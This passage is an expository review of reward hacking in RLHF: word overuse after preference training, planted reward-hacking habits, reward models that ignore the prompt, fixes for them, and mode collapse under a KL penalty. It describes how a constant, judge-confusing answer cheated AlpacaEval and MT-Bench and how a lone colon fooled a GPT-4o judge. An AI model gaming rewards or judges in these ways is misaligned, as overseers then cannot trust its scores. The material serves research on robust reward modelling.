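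*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) is one of the more direct attempts to tie such words to preference training. Juzek and Ward had two versions of a small Llama 3.2 model, one from before preference training and one from after, continue 9,853 medical abstracts. The later version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, up from 0.6, and the verb "underscore" 124.9 times, up from 4.3. It used 814 words significantly more often than the earlier version did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors had.

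Juzek and Ward then asked people to choose between two abstracts of similar length, one of which had more of these words. People chose the abstract with more of them in 52.4 per cent of the 4,039 usable ratings. Even this slight preference could have a large effect, because a policy that keeps moving towards higher-scoring answers can end up using the words constantly.

But the result is less clear for individual words. Raters chose the word-heavy abstract only 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word that had risen most. Perhaps they had learned to recognize it as a sign of AI writing, as people seem to have done with "delve" in Juzek and Ward's earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024). The two Llama versions also differ in more than preference training, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. And some words increased because the later version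 followed the prompt more closely. "Radar" rose by 2,590 per cent because several abstracts were about radar and the later version stuck to the subject better.

Stock content can also come from the chat template, the set of markers around each prompt that show who is speaking. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Format* that models usually gave less varied answers with the template than with the bare instruction. This was true even of a model trained only on example answers, without preference training. A recurring topic therefore does not by itself show that a reward favoured it.

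### Planting a habit on purpose

Researchers can show that a reward caused a habit by adding the reward themselves. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with an ordinary judge plus a bonus for one habit per run, which was using specific words, following a fixed format, including phrases of blessing or praising its own answer. Because the bonus was available on every prompt, these runs show how a habit takes over during training, but not how it spreads to prompts where it isn't rewarded.

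The habit began to spread rapidly in six of the eight runs. The table compares the step at which this happened with how often the habit accompanied successful answers in the first 60 steps. An odds ratio above 1 means the habit was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. The final column gives the trained model's score on a separate test of the same kind of task.

| Task | Rewarded habit | Early odds ratio | Take-off step | Final score |
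|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Following instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health questions | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

On both tasks, habits that had accompanied good answers began to spread sooner. This fits hitchhiking, since ordinary training would make such habits more common before the bonus had much effect. But there were only six runs, and the habits also differed in other ways. Once a habit began to spread, it usually did so quickly. The fixed format spread more slowly, probably because it was harder to produce. When directly asked, the untrained model produced it only 66 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the specific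 words.

### Is a rare tic overoptimization?

The goblin mentions meet only part of the definition of overoptimization, which requires true quality to fall. A reward favoured them, and nobody had wanted them in unrelated answers. But OpenAI said that a single little goblin could be charming, and it published no measurements showing that the overall quality of answers had fallen.

Mentions of goblins outside the Nerdy personality fit the definition especially poorly. The Nerdy reward didn't apply there, so they didn't raise that score and were a side effect of what the model had learned elsewhere. Within Nerdy responses, the reward did favour them, and some users may have enjoyed the first few. We can't tell from the number of mentions whether the habit eventually made those responses worse.

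The planted habits show that the harm to performance can vary. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the model scored 31.7 on following instructions before training and 33.3 after ordinary training without a bonus. All three runs with a planted habit ended below the starting score. On health questions, the model started at 42.8 and reached 47.4 without a bonus. The run that rewarded specific words ended at 44.4, so the model still improved, but by less than it did without the bonus. The final scores don't show whether that run scored higher earlier in training.

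A developer who notices a mention of goblins in an answer about spreadsheets therefore has good reason to look for a misplaced reward or contaminated training data. The developer would need to measure the quality of the answers before concluding that training had gone on too long.

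## Why do reward models pay for text that ignores the prompt, and can this be corrected?

In the experiments with planted habits, researchers deliberately added a reward bonus that the policy could get on every prompt. A reward model can also learn such a bonus from ordinary preference data, because the usual training method rarely requires it to use the prompt. Several corrections make reward models more accurate, but tests of them mostly measure benchmark scores, not whether the resulting policies depend more on their prompts.

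### Learning preferences without reading the prompt

Each example in the preference data has a prompt x, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the gap between the reward model's scores r for the two answers into a probability that the chosen answer wins:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a gap of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent and a gap of 4 gives 98 per cent. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it falls whenever the gap grows, whatever the reason.

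Suppose there are only two training examples. For a question about the capital of Peru, the rater chose "Lima is the capital of Peru" over "Possibly Cusco". For a request for a lasagne recipe, the rater chose a full recipe over "Buy a frozen one". A reward model that never sees the prompts can learn to score both chosen answers 2 and both rejected answers −2. Its average loss is then 0.018, compared with 0.693 for a model that gives every answer the same score. The flaw shows only when someone pairs the answers with other prompts. This model would score "Lima is the capital of Peru" four points above "Buy a frozen one" as a reply to the recipe request.

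A reward model has to use the prompt when the same two answers appear under different prompts with opposite preferences. Suppose the data also include a request for a dinner that needs no cooking, and the rater preferred the frozen lasagne to the recipe. If a model that ignores prompts scores the recipe g higher than the frozen lasagne, its losses on the two lasagne examples are log(1 + e^(−g)) and log(1 + e^g). Their average is lowest at g = 0, where it is 0.693, so the model can do no better than guess. But such conflicts are rare because, as Mao, Xu and colleagues point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025), there are vastly more possible answers than training examples, so different examples typically contain different pairs.

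A reward model can't apply memorized scores to new answers, but it can score them without the prompt by using a simple feature of the text, such as length. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which 80 per cent of the chosen answers are the longer ones. A model could be right 80 per cent of the time on this dataset just by counting words. Scoring every longer answer about 1.4 higher than the shorter one would reduce the loss from 0.693 to 0.50 without using the prompts. In the 700,000 real examples that the team used, the chosen answer was longer about 60 per cent of the time.

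Bold type, emojis and stock phrases can affect reward in the same way as length. Liu and colleagues also show that if such a feature always accompanies good quality, it's impossible to tell from preference data which of the two the raters cared about, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

### Swapping the prompt

Mao and colleagues tested how much a publicly available reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, relies on the prompt. They took pairs of answers from two of the datasets used to train it and computed the gap between the two scores, first under the original prompt and then under randomly chosen prompts from the same dataset. The new gaps were centred on the original ones. For example, if the model scored one lasagne recipe three points above another, it would typically still score it about three points higher when both were presented as answers to a question about Peru.

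With an ideal reward model, the gap would usually shrink towards zero, because neither recipe answers the question. Some gap can remain, since an answer full of insults is worse than a polite one under almost any prompt, and it is reasonable to reward qualities that matter everywhere. But a policy can collect this reward without doing what the user asked, and the rewarded quality, such as bold type, may have no value of its own.

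The swapped-prompt test covered only one reward model. A later benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), tests more directly whether reward models follow the prompt. It starts with four answers in different styles and adds a prompt to suit each one. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one with a request for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Given two of these answers, a model that ignored the prompt would prefer the same one under both prompts, so it would be right half the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was right 70.0 per cent of the time, and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B 64.7 per cent. Both evidently use the prompt but often miss what it asks for. The prompts call for different styles, and a change of style is harder to detect than a change of topic.

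### Splitting a score into two parts

Mao and colleagues divide the reward into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the answer, and a prompt-related part:

r(x, y) = r_related(x, y) + r_free(y)

Only gaps between scores affect the training loss, so in practice they split the gap. For two given answers, let Δ(x) be the gap under prompt x, and let c be the prompt-free part of it. They choose c so that

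average over prompts of σ(Δ(x) − c) = 1/2

After subtracting c, the model has no overall preference between the two answers before it is given the prompt. Mao and colleagues derive this condition from information theory. They require the prompt-related preference to carry no information about the prompt-free preference, but to be as informative as possible otherwise.

The average on the left always falls as c rises, so a binary search can find the right value. Suppose a recipe leads its rival by 5 points under its own prompt and by 2 points under each of two others, with all three prompts weighted equally. With c = 3, the average is 0.47, which is slightly too low, so c must be smaller. With c = 1.5, it is 0.74, which is too high. Repeatedly halving the interval gives a c of about 2.84. This means 2.84 points of the recipe's 5-point lead are prompt-free, and the other 2.16 depend on the prompt.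 The search needs no additional reward model.

However, the method weights each real prompt by how likely it was to produce those two answers, so a question about Peru has almost no influence on a comparison of recipes. If only one prompt could plausibly have produced a pair of answers, the condition holds only when c equals the whole gap, and the method classifies the whole gap as prompt-free. The split is therefore most meaningful for answers that many different prompts could have produced.

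Mao and colleagues advise against discarding the prompt-free part of the reward and training policies on the rest. The two parts may not simply add up, which makes the prompt-related part too inaccurate to use as a score. They use the split only to decide which examples to train on.

### Deleting the question

Reward models can neglect the prompt even when they aren't trained on pairs of answers. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied reward models for mathematics, which learn from labels that mark whether a solution is correct. They scored 32 solutions to each question with the question intact, then scored them again after deleting the question, replacing it with a different one or changing its numbers at random.

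Deleting the question changed the scores least. Replacing it changed them more, and altering the numbers changed them most, especially on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. These effects show that the models did not completely ignore the question.

The team also used the reward models to pick the best of several solutions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four sets of problems. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics wrote the solutions for the two Skywork reward models, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote those for the other two.

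| Reward model | Solutions per question | No selection | Question intact | Question deleted | Question replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork, 7B | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, scores the outcome | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, scores each step | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

In the Skywork results, deleting the question lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, but selection had improved accuracy by only two or three points, so there was little improvement to lose. The Llama results are more informative. These reward models kept roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the improvement from selection when the question was deleted, but did slightly worse than no selection when given the wrong question.

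Deleting the question also removes less information than it seems to. A worked solution usually repeats the question's numbers and sets up the same equations, so a reward model can infer much of the question from the solution. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models mainly check whether the solution is consistent with itself and with any question they receive. That fits the results better than the idea that the models don't use the question.

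This kind of checking misses text that would suit any prompt. The reward model lowers the score of a solution about trains when the question is about apples, because the two contradict each other, but "Let us work through this carefully" wouldn't contradict a question about either. Penalizing contradictions can therefore stop a policy from reusing one specific solution everywhere, but not from reusing an opening, a format or a reassuring ending. This is a prediction from Xu and colleagues' results, since they didn't train a policy or test generic phrases, but it is consistent with the judge that accepted "Thought Process:" in place of an answer.

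The prediction has a limit, at least for mathematics. Removing the reasoning and keeping only the final answer changed the scores more than any other deletion did. To score highly with these models, a policy would probably still need to write something that looked like a full solution. It could do so by filling a template, much like the invented lasagne one, with numbers from the question.

### A constant answer that won a benchmark

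Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, showed that an LLM judge can favour an answer that ignores the prompt. They tested a program that gives the same answer to all 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares each answer with one from a reference model. The constant answer had a win rate of 86.5 per cent after the benchmark's standard adjustment for length. The best verified result for a real model at the time was 57.5 per cent.

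The same approach scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test with 80 instructions, while the best verified model scored 8.96. The team designed its answers without using any of the benchmarks' instructions.

The winning answer was engineered to confuse the judge about what it was comparing, so its success doesn't show that the judge favours generic text. Zheng and colleagues also tried ordinary constant answers that contained only self-praise or a claim to meet every criterion, and these won less than 1 per cent of the time. A policy is unlikely to find the engineered text during training, and the simpler texts would have failed as complete answers.

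Still, a policy can learn to give stock answers even if the reward model scores them below GPT-4's answers. Under GRPO, a stock answer only has to score higher than the policy's other answers to the same prompt, and a stock phrase in an otherwise useful answer only has to raise the score slightly.

There is no good evidence that judges in general have since been fixed. Zheng and colleagues tried two defences, rewording the judge's instructions and filtering out improbable text, and neither worked reliably. Nine months later, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o accepted a lone colon as a correct answer for up to 35 per cent of the questions in a set. Their results with retrained judges suggest that the weakness can be at least partly corrected, but neither study covers the newest judges.

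### Pairing answers with the wrong prompts

The most direct correction is to add the examples that ordinary preference data lack. Liu and colleagues start from a causal graph of a rater's preference. The prompt and the two answers determine a contextual signal, which is how well each answer follows the prompt. The answers alone determine an artifact, which covers length, format and stock phrases. The rater's preference may depend on both. Liu and colleagues aim to train a reward model whose preferences don't depend on the artifact.

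For each training example, the researchers borrow the answers from two other examples chosen at random. They now have six answers for one prompt, of which two belong to it and four don't. The original pair keeps its label. There are 14 other possible pairs:

- In eight pairs, only one answer belongs to the prompt, and it wins, even if the rater originally rejected it.
- In six pairs, neither answer belongs to the prompt, and the label is a tie.

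If the prompt asks for the capital of Peru and both borrowed answers are lasagne recipes, one with bold headings, labelling them a tie trains the reward model to give no credit for bold headings alone. Most of the new examples are too easy to be useful, so the team ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This left 2.4 million training examples, including the original 700,000.

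Liu and colleagues tested the resulting reward model on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have one better and one worse answer. Accuracy rose from 51.5 to 65.6 per cent on difficult conversations and from 78.5 to 83.9 per cent on safety, but fell from 94.6 to 90.6 per cent on reasoning. They suggest that mathematics and code are less affected by such artifacts, and that checking against the known answer would be a better reward for these tasks.

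They then used each reward model to pick the best and worst of five answers to each prompt, and trained a policy directly on those pairs with DPO. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 33.5 to 52.5 per cent. Much of this improvement may have come from correcting a preference for length, since ODIN, an earlier method that targets only length, reached 48.3 per cent in the same test. Without the adjustment for length, the win rate rose only from 41.1 to 43.3 per cent, while the average answer shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters.

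Another experiment came closer to measuring prompt-independent output. The team added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen answers in the training data, so that the phrase became a sign of a good answer. They then sampled 8 or 64 answers to each test prompt, inserted the phrase into some of them at random and counted how often each reward model selected an answer containing it. The ordinary model did so more often than the corrected one. The experiment counts one phrase across unrelated prompts, but the researchers inserted that phrase themselves, so it doesn't show whether a policy in training would have adopted it.

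The method is also limited because all the ties involve answers that don't belong to the prompt. A flexible reward model could fit every new example by ignoring bold type in irrelevant answers while still rewarding it in relevant ones. The planted-phrase experiment suggests that the corrected model didn't rely entirely on this strategy, but the new examples don't rule it out.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds training examples that make it harder for a reward model to reward text that ignores the prompt. It, too, labels two answers as tied when it places them under an irrelevant question. It also uses a language model to edit relevant answers, making one important quality, such as factual accuracy, better or worse. These edits teach the reward model which qualities should decide between two answers that are both on topic.

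In one variant, the team rewrote the rejected answer to match the content of the chosen one while keeping the rejected answer's style, then labelled the two as tied. This addresses the loophole because both answers are relevant and differ mainly in style. This variant did best on reWordBench, which tests whether harmless changes such as paraphrasing or stray punctuation change a model's rankings. Another variant, which paired both answers with an irrelevant question and labelled them as tied, did best on RewardBench. The rewriting is imperfect, though, because a language model can easily change an answer's content while matching its style.

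### Choosing which examples to learn from

Mao and colleagues keep the training examples the same but change when the reward model learns from them. They calculate the prompt-free part of the reward gap for every pair in each batch, train on the pairs where it is small or negative, and put the others back to be redrawn a limited number of times. If the prompt-free part already strongly favours the chosen answer, the model may be ranking the pair correctly without relying on the prompt, and more training on it could strengthen that bias. If the prompt-free part favours the rejected answer, training on the pair helps to correct the bias.

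The first test of the new ordering used data with a known flaw. In 80 per cent of the examples, the chosen answer was the longer one. Ordinary training quickly produced a preference for length, and a small model averaged 50.6 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 55.8 per cent under the new ordering.

A second artificial dataset included conflicting examples that should force a reward model to use the prompt. The researchers copied some examples, swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and added a sentence to the prompt asking for the longest or shortest possible response, so that the reversed choice made sense. A model that used this sentence could have learned from both versions. With ordinary training, however, the model scored 46.4 per cent, well below the 52.0 per cent it reached without the added examples. With the new ordering, it scored 51.6 per cent.

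Conflicting examples don't automatically teach a model to use the prompt. The model learned an easier rule based on length, even though that rule conflicted with the original examples. The new ordering prevented most of the damage, but Mao and colleagues explain that it did so by prioritizing the original examples. This is stronger evidence that the method avoids a bad shortcut than that it teaches the model to follow length instructions.

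On real preference data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's RewardBench average rose from 72 to 82 per cent. The policies' length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 also rose, from 35.8 to 44.7 per cent when the reward model picked the best of 32 answers and from 30.5 to 40.6 per cent with DPO.

### Reconstructing the prompt from the answer

If an answer responds closely to its prompt, a reader should be able to guess the prompt from the answer. Lu, Yang and colleagues turn this idea into a training signal in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026). They collected 20,000 prompts with four answers each, one from the original dataset and three from different language models. They trained a decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from a representation of each answer. Answers to the same prompt share content that responds to it,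 while their individual quirks tend to cancel out.

The decoder's error becomes a score s, and a lower score means that the answer reveals more about the prompt. The training loss for the reward model changes from −log σ(r_c − r_r) to

−log σ((r_c − r_r) + k(s_c − s_r))

where c and r mark the chosen and rejected answers and k sets the strength of the correction. If the chosen answer reveals more about the prompt, s_c − s_r is negative, so the loss is higher and training pushes the two rewards further apart. If the chosen answer reveals less, the push is weaker. The reward model therefore learns most from the cases where raters preferred the answer that was more closely tied to the prompt.

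To test the decoder, the researchers had a language model rewrite good answers to be longer or more flattering while keeping the facts. The decoder gave the original a better score than the rewrite 87.7 per cent of the time. But it did no better than chance at telling chosen answers from rejected ones, because it measures how connected an answer is to the prompt rather than how good the answer is.

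The team also compared two longer versions of the same answers, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted slightly from the question. An ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model scored the on-topic version higher 50.0 per cent of the time, the same as guessing. The corrected model did so 64.2 per cent of the time, a clear improvement, but it still scored the drifting version higher in more than a third of cases.

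Of these corrections, this one comes closest to rewarding input dependence directly, so it has the same limits as that idea. The lasagne template names its topic, so the decoder would probably give it a good score. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their score can favour on-topic but false answers.

Refusals cause the opposite problem. "I can't help with that" may be the right reply to a dangerous request, but it reveals almost nothing about the prompt. The researchers therefore switched the correction off for the most extreme cases, about 7 per cent of the training data. Even so, accuracy on safety fell from 89.7 to 88.2 per cent.

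*GRAM* (2025) first trains the reward model to write pairs of answers to prompts, without preference labels, and then trains it on preferences. The reasoning is that ordinary language-model training doesn't teach a model to judge how an answer corresponds to its prompt.

### Do better reward models lead to better policies?

The table compares the average RewardBench accuracy of three newer corrections with that of an ordinary reward model and the wrong-prompt method from *RRM*, which each team reproduced on its own data. Scores in different rows aren't comparable because the teams used different data and starting models. In Liu and colleagues' original experiment, the wrong-prompt method raised accuracy from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent.

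| Newer correction | Ordinary model (%) | Wrong-prompt method (%) | Newer correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited answers, and ties under irrelevant questions | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Ordering the training examples | 72 | 77 | 82 |
| Reconstructing the prompt | 83.2 | 85.9 | 86.8 |

Every correction helped, but a good RewardBench score alone doesn't establish that a model now uses the prompt. Like the training data, RewardBench generally compares two answers to the same prompt, so a model can score well by judging only the answers. The tests with swapped prompts, off-topic rewrites or planted phrases are more informative, but each team ran only one or two of them.

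There is less evidence about policies. Liu et al. and Mao et al. trained policies with DPO and also used their reward models to select from samples. Srivastava et al. and Lu et al. report only selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. In Lu et al.'s test with eight samples, the length-adjusted win rate rose only from 48.3 to 49.9 per cent, even though the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench had improved by 3.6 points.

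These teams' main results rely largely on win rates and similar scores, and none include a measure of how much the policy's outputs depend on its prompts. Liu and colleagues and Mao and colleagues evaluated their policies on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench, but Zheng and colleagues got excellent scores on both benchmarks with a constant answer. There is no reason to suspect that the corrected policies did anything similar, but a high score on these tests can't rule out a pattern that appears in every answer.

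*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing for overoptimization. Its reward model divides its internal representation of the prompt and answer into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. A second component predicts people's preferences from the other part, and training alters the representation until those predictions fail. This is meant to collect length, flattery and other irrelevant features in the part that doesn't affect the reward.

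The researchers trained policies with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and tracked the predicted reward and the true accuracy on mathematics questions. With the ordinary reward model and two earlier alternatives, accuracy fell to varying degrees as training continued. With the new reward model, predicted reward and accuracy moved together. Its final accuracy on the main test sets was 74.0 per cent, compared with 67.8 per cent for the ordinary reward model and 66.9 per cent before reinforcement learning.

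They also repeated the experiment with "Sure, here is the response:", adding the phrase to 80 per cent of the chosen answers and 20 per cent of the rejected ones in the training data. On test data where the phrase appeared equally often in both, the ordinary reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than after training on clean data, while the new model's was only 1.7 points lower. It isn't obvious why the method works so well, since the phrase did predict preferences in the altered training data, and nothing in the loss identifies it as irrelevant.

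InfoRM, one of the earlier alternatives, is another case in which a reward model's accuracy was a poor predictor of how well the resulting policy performed. It ranked 66.1 per cent of the mathematics pairs correctly, close to the ordinary model's 67.9 per cent. But the policy trained with InfoRM reached an accuracy of only 48.0 per cent, about 20 points below the policy trained with the ordinary model. It is unclear from these figures whether the failing policy had begun to give similar answers to different problems or had become wrong in a different way on each one.

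## How is this related to mode collapse?

Mode collapse is a loss of variety in a model's answers to one prompt. It is a different failure from prompt independence, though a model can have both. Researchers often call both "mode collapse", so it can be unclear which one a report of collapse refers to. An identity from information theory separates the two, and a formula for the best policy under a KL penalty predicts when optimizing reward should lead to each.

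### Two kinds of variety

Entropy measures variety in bits. A model that always produces the same output has an entropy of 0 bits, one that chooses evenly between two outputs has 1 bit, and one that chooses evenly among four has 2 bits. If output y has probability p(y), the entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) pools the outputs to all prompts, so H(Y) is the total variety of everything the model writes. One can also fix a prompt, sample it many times, measure the entropy of those samples and average the result over prompts. This gives the within-prompt entropy, H(Y|X). The rest of the variety comes from differences between prompts, and it is the input dependence, I(X;Y). So

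H(Y) = I(X;Y) + H(Y|X)

Each term on the right can be high or low, so there are four possible states. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues named these states to describe the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but they apply to any output. The table gives an invented example of each state, using two equally likely prompts, one for a lasagne recipe and one for the capital of Peru. All figures are in bits.

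| State | Example | Input dependence | Within-prompt entropy | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | Either of two recipes for lasagne, and either of two sentences naming Lima for Peru | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Compressed reasoning | Always the same recipe, and always "Lima" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Template collapse | One of four vague pleasantries, chosen at random, for both prompts | 0 | 2 | 2 |
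| Low-entropy collapse | "Thank you for this thoughtful question" for both prompts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mode collapse within a prompt means that outputs for the same prompt have low entropy, while prompt independence means that outputs depend little on the prompt. Compressed reasoning has only the first failure, template collapse has only the second, and low-entropy collapse has both. The policy that answered almost everything with "Thought Process:" came very close to low-entropy collapse.

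Total entropy is 2 bits both for the model with good, varied answers and for the model that picks pleasantries at random, so it cannot be used to distinguish them. Within-prompt entropy is more misleading, since it is highest for the model that picks pleasantries. Wang and colleagues warn that developers who monitor only entropy will miss template collapse, which they attribute mainly to a weak reward signal.

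High input dependence doesn't guarantee good answers either. With two equally likely prompts, input dependence is at most 1 bit, and both the lasagne template and a real recipe reach that limit.

Low within-prompt entropy is not always a fault, since a model asked for the capital of Peru should answer "Lima" every time. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, therefore compare the model with a target, such as people's answers to a survey. They calculate how often two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divide the model's rate by the target's. A ratio above 1 means mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means too much variety.

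On three large social surveys, three of the four small models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the ratio was based on the similarity between pairs of programs, the models started between 0.74 and 1.64, so some of them wrote more varied programs than people did. Training on enough human answers brought the ratios close to 1 on the surveys and moved them towards 1 on the programming problems. Whether a model has mode collapse therefore depends on the task and on its training data. The ratio can't detect prompt independence, because it compares only answers to the same prompt.

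### The best policy under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a known ideal solution. For one prompt x, a policy q has the objective

J(q) = Σ q(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ q(y|x) log [q(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the reference model π_ref, and β sets how much it costs. Logarithms are natural from here on, except in entropies. The solution is

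π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why, take the logarithm of both sides and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log [π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into J(q) cancels the reference model and leaves

J(q) = β log Z(x) − β Σ q(y|x) log [q(y|x) / π\*(y|x)]

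The first term is the same for every policy. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between q and π\*, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when q equals π\*. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof for each prompt separately, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an equivalent proof for a single set of outputs.

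The effect of β is easiest to see by comparing two outputs, a and b. Z(x) cancels, so

log [π\*(a|x) / π\*(b|x)] = log [π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x)] + [r(x,a) − r(x,b)] / β

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to argue that loss of variety often results from optimizing the objective correctly, not from a fault in the algorithm. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one scores 0.1 higher. With β = 0.001, a common setting, the best policy makes the higher-scoring answer e^100 (more than 10^43) times as likely as the other. A small β therefore concentrates each prompt's outputs on the highest-scoring answers.

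Mode collapse on each prompt makes the answers to different prompts alike only if the same output scores highest under every prompt. In Mao and colleagues' terms, a stock phrase beats a good recipe under the lasagne prompt only if its lead on the prompt-free part of the reward is larger than its deficit on the prompt-related part. If the stock phrase beats its closest rival in this way under every prompt, a small enough β drives the policy to the stock phrase everywhere. If it does so under no prompt, the policy settles on each prompt's own highest-scoring answer, which is mode collapse without prompt independence.

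The formula assumes that a policy can set its probabilities for each prompt separately. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training by majority vote could lead it to answer "1" to every question.

### A stock phrase takes over

Suppose there are two equally likely prompts and three possible outputs: the right answer to the first prompt, the right answer to the second, and a stock phrase. Under either prompt, the reference model gives the right answer with probability 0.90, the other prompt's answer with probability 0.09 and the stock phrase with probability 0.01. The rewards are 1, 0 and 1.5, so the reward is flawed and overpays for the stock phrase. The formula then gives these policies, with entropies in bits and small mismatches due to rounding:

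| Policy | Right answer | Stock phrase | Average reward | Input dependence | Within-prompt entropy | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 1.07 |
| β = 1 | 0.95 | 0.017 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 1.11 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.31 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 1.50 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The average reward rises all the way down the table, while accuracy rises slightly and then collapses. This is reward overoptimization in miniature.

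After subtracting the KL penalty, the stock phrase scores higher than the right answer when β is below about 0.11. Always giving the stock phrase incurs a KL penalty of β × log(1/0.01), or about 4.6β, while always giving the right answer incurs only about 0.1β. The stock phrase's reward is 0.5 higher, which outweighs the extra penalty when 4.5β is less than 0.5. GX-Chen and colleagues give the general version of this condition. In a simulation with two good regions of outputs, they predicted that the policy would switch from one region to the other at β ≈ 0.13, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

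Within-prompt entropy first falls from 0.52 to 0.34 bits because the policy is making fewer mistakes. It then rises to 0.96 bits as the stock phrase takes over, because the policy now has two likely outputs, and it falls almost to zero only when the takeover is nearly complete. Someone watching for a drop in entropy would therefore raise the alarm while the policy was improving and miss the takeover until it was nearly complete. Total entropy also rises during the takeover.

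Input dependence does better, but it falls at the same time as accuracy, not before it. By β = 0.1 the model almost never gives the other prompt's answer, so nearly every output is either the right answer, which identifies the prompt, or the stock phrase, which gives no information about it. From then on, input dependence in bits almost exactly equals the probability of a right answer.

The rows can also stand for stages of a single training run with no penalty. Imagine an idealized algorithm that multiplies each output's probability by exp(0.1r) at every step and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After n steps, it reaches exactly the policy that the formula gives for β = 10/n, so the last three rows are steps 10, 100 and 200. Real algorithms follow this path only roughly, but it puts the events in order:

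- Accuracy peaks at about step 19, at 96 per cent.
- Within-prompt entropy reaches its lowest point at about step 21.
- Input dependence peaks at about step 34, when accuracy has already slipped to 94 per cent.
- The stock phrase overtakes the right answer at step 90.

Input dependence peaks late because the policy is still learning not to give the other prompt's answer, and for a while this adds more information about the prompt than the stock phrase removes. The stock phrase becomes more common from the first step. The order could be different with other numbers, so the example proves only that input dependence can lag behind accuracy.

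If the stock phrase earned 0.9 instead of 1.5, the policy at β = 0.05 would give the right answer more than 99.8 per cent of the time. Within-prompt entropy would be 0.02 bits, about as low as in the collapsed policy, so it would barely distinguish the working policy from the broken one. But input dependence would be almost 1 bit, its maximum.

### Restoring variety doesn't correct the reward

Remedies for mode collapse may not help with prompt independence and can make it worse. GX-Chen and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards of all answers that score above a chosen threshold. The adjustment cancels differences in reward and reference probability, so the best policy gives each of these answers the same probability. They report gains in both quality and variety for language models and models that design molecules.

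In the stock-phrase example, the stock phrase scores higher than the right answer, so no threshold can admit the right answer and exclude the stock phrase. With a threshold of 1, the adjusted policy would use the stock phrase about half the time at every β in the table. This is better than 99.6 per cent at β = 0.05 but far worse than 1.7 per cent at β = 1.

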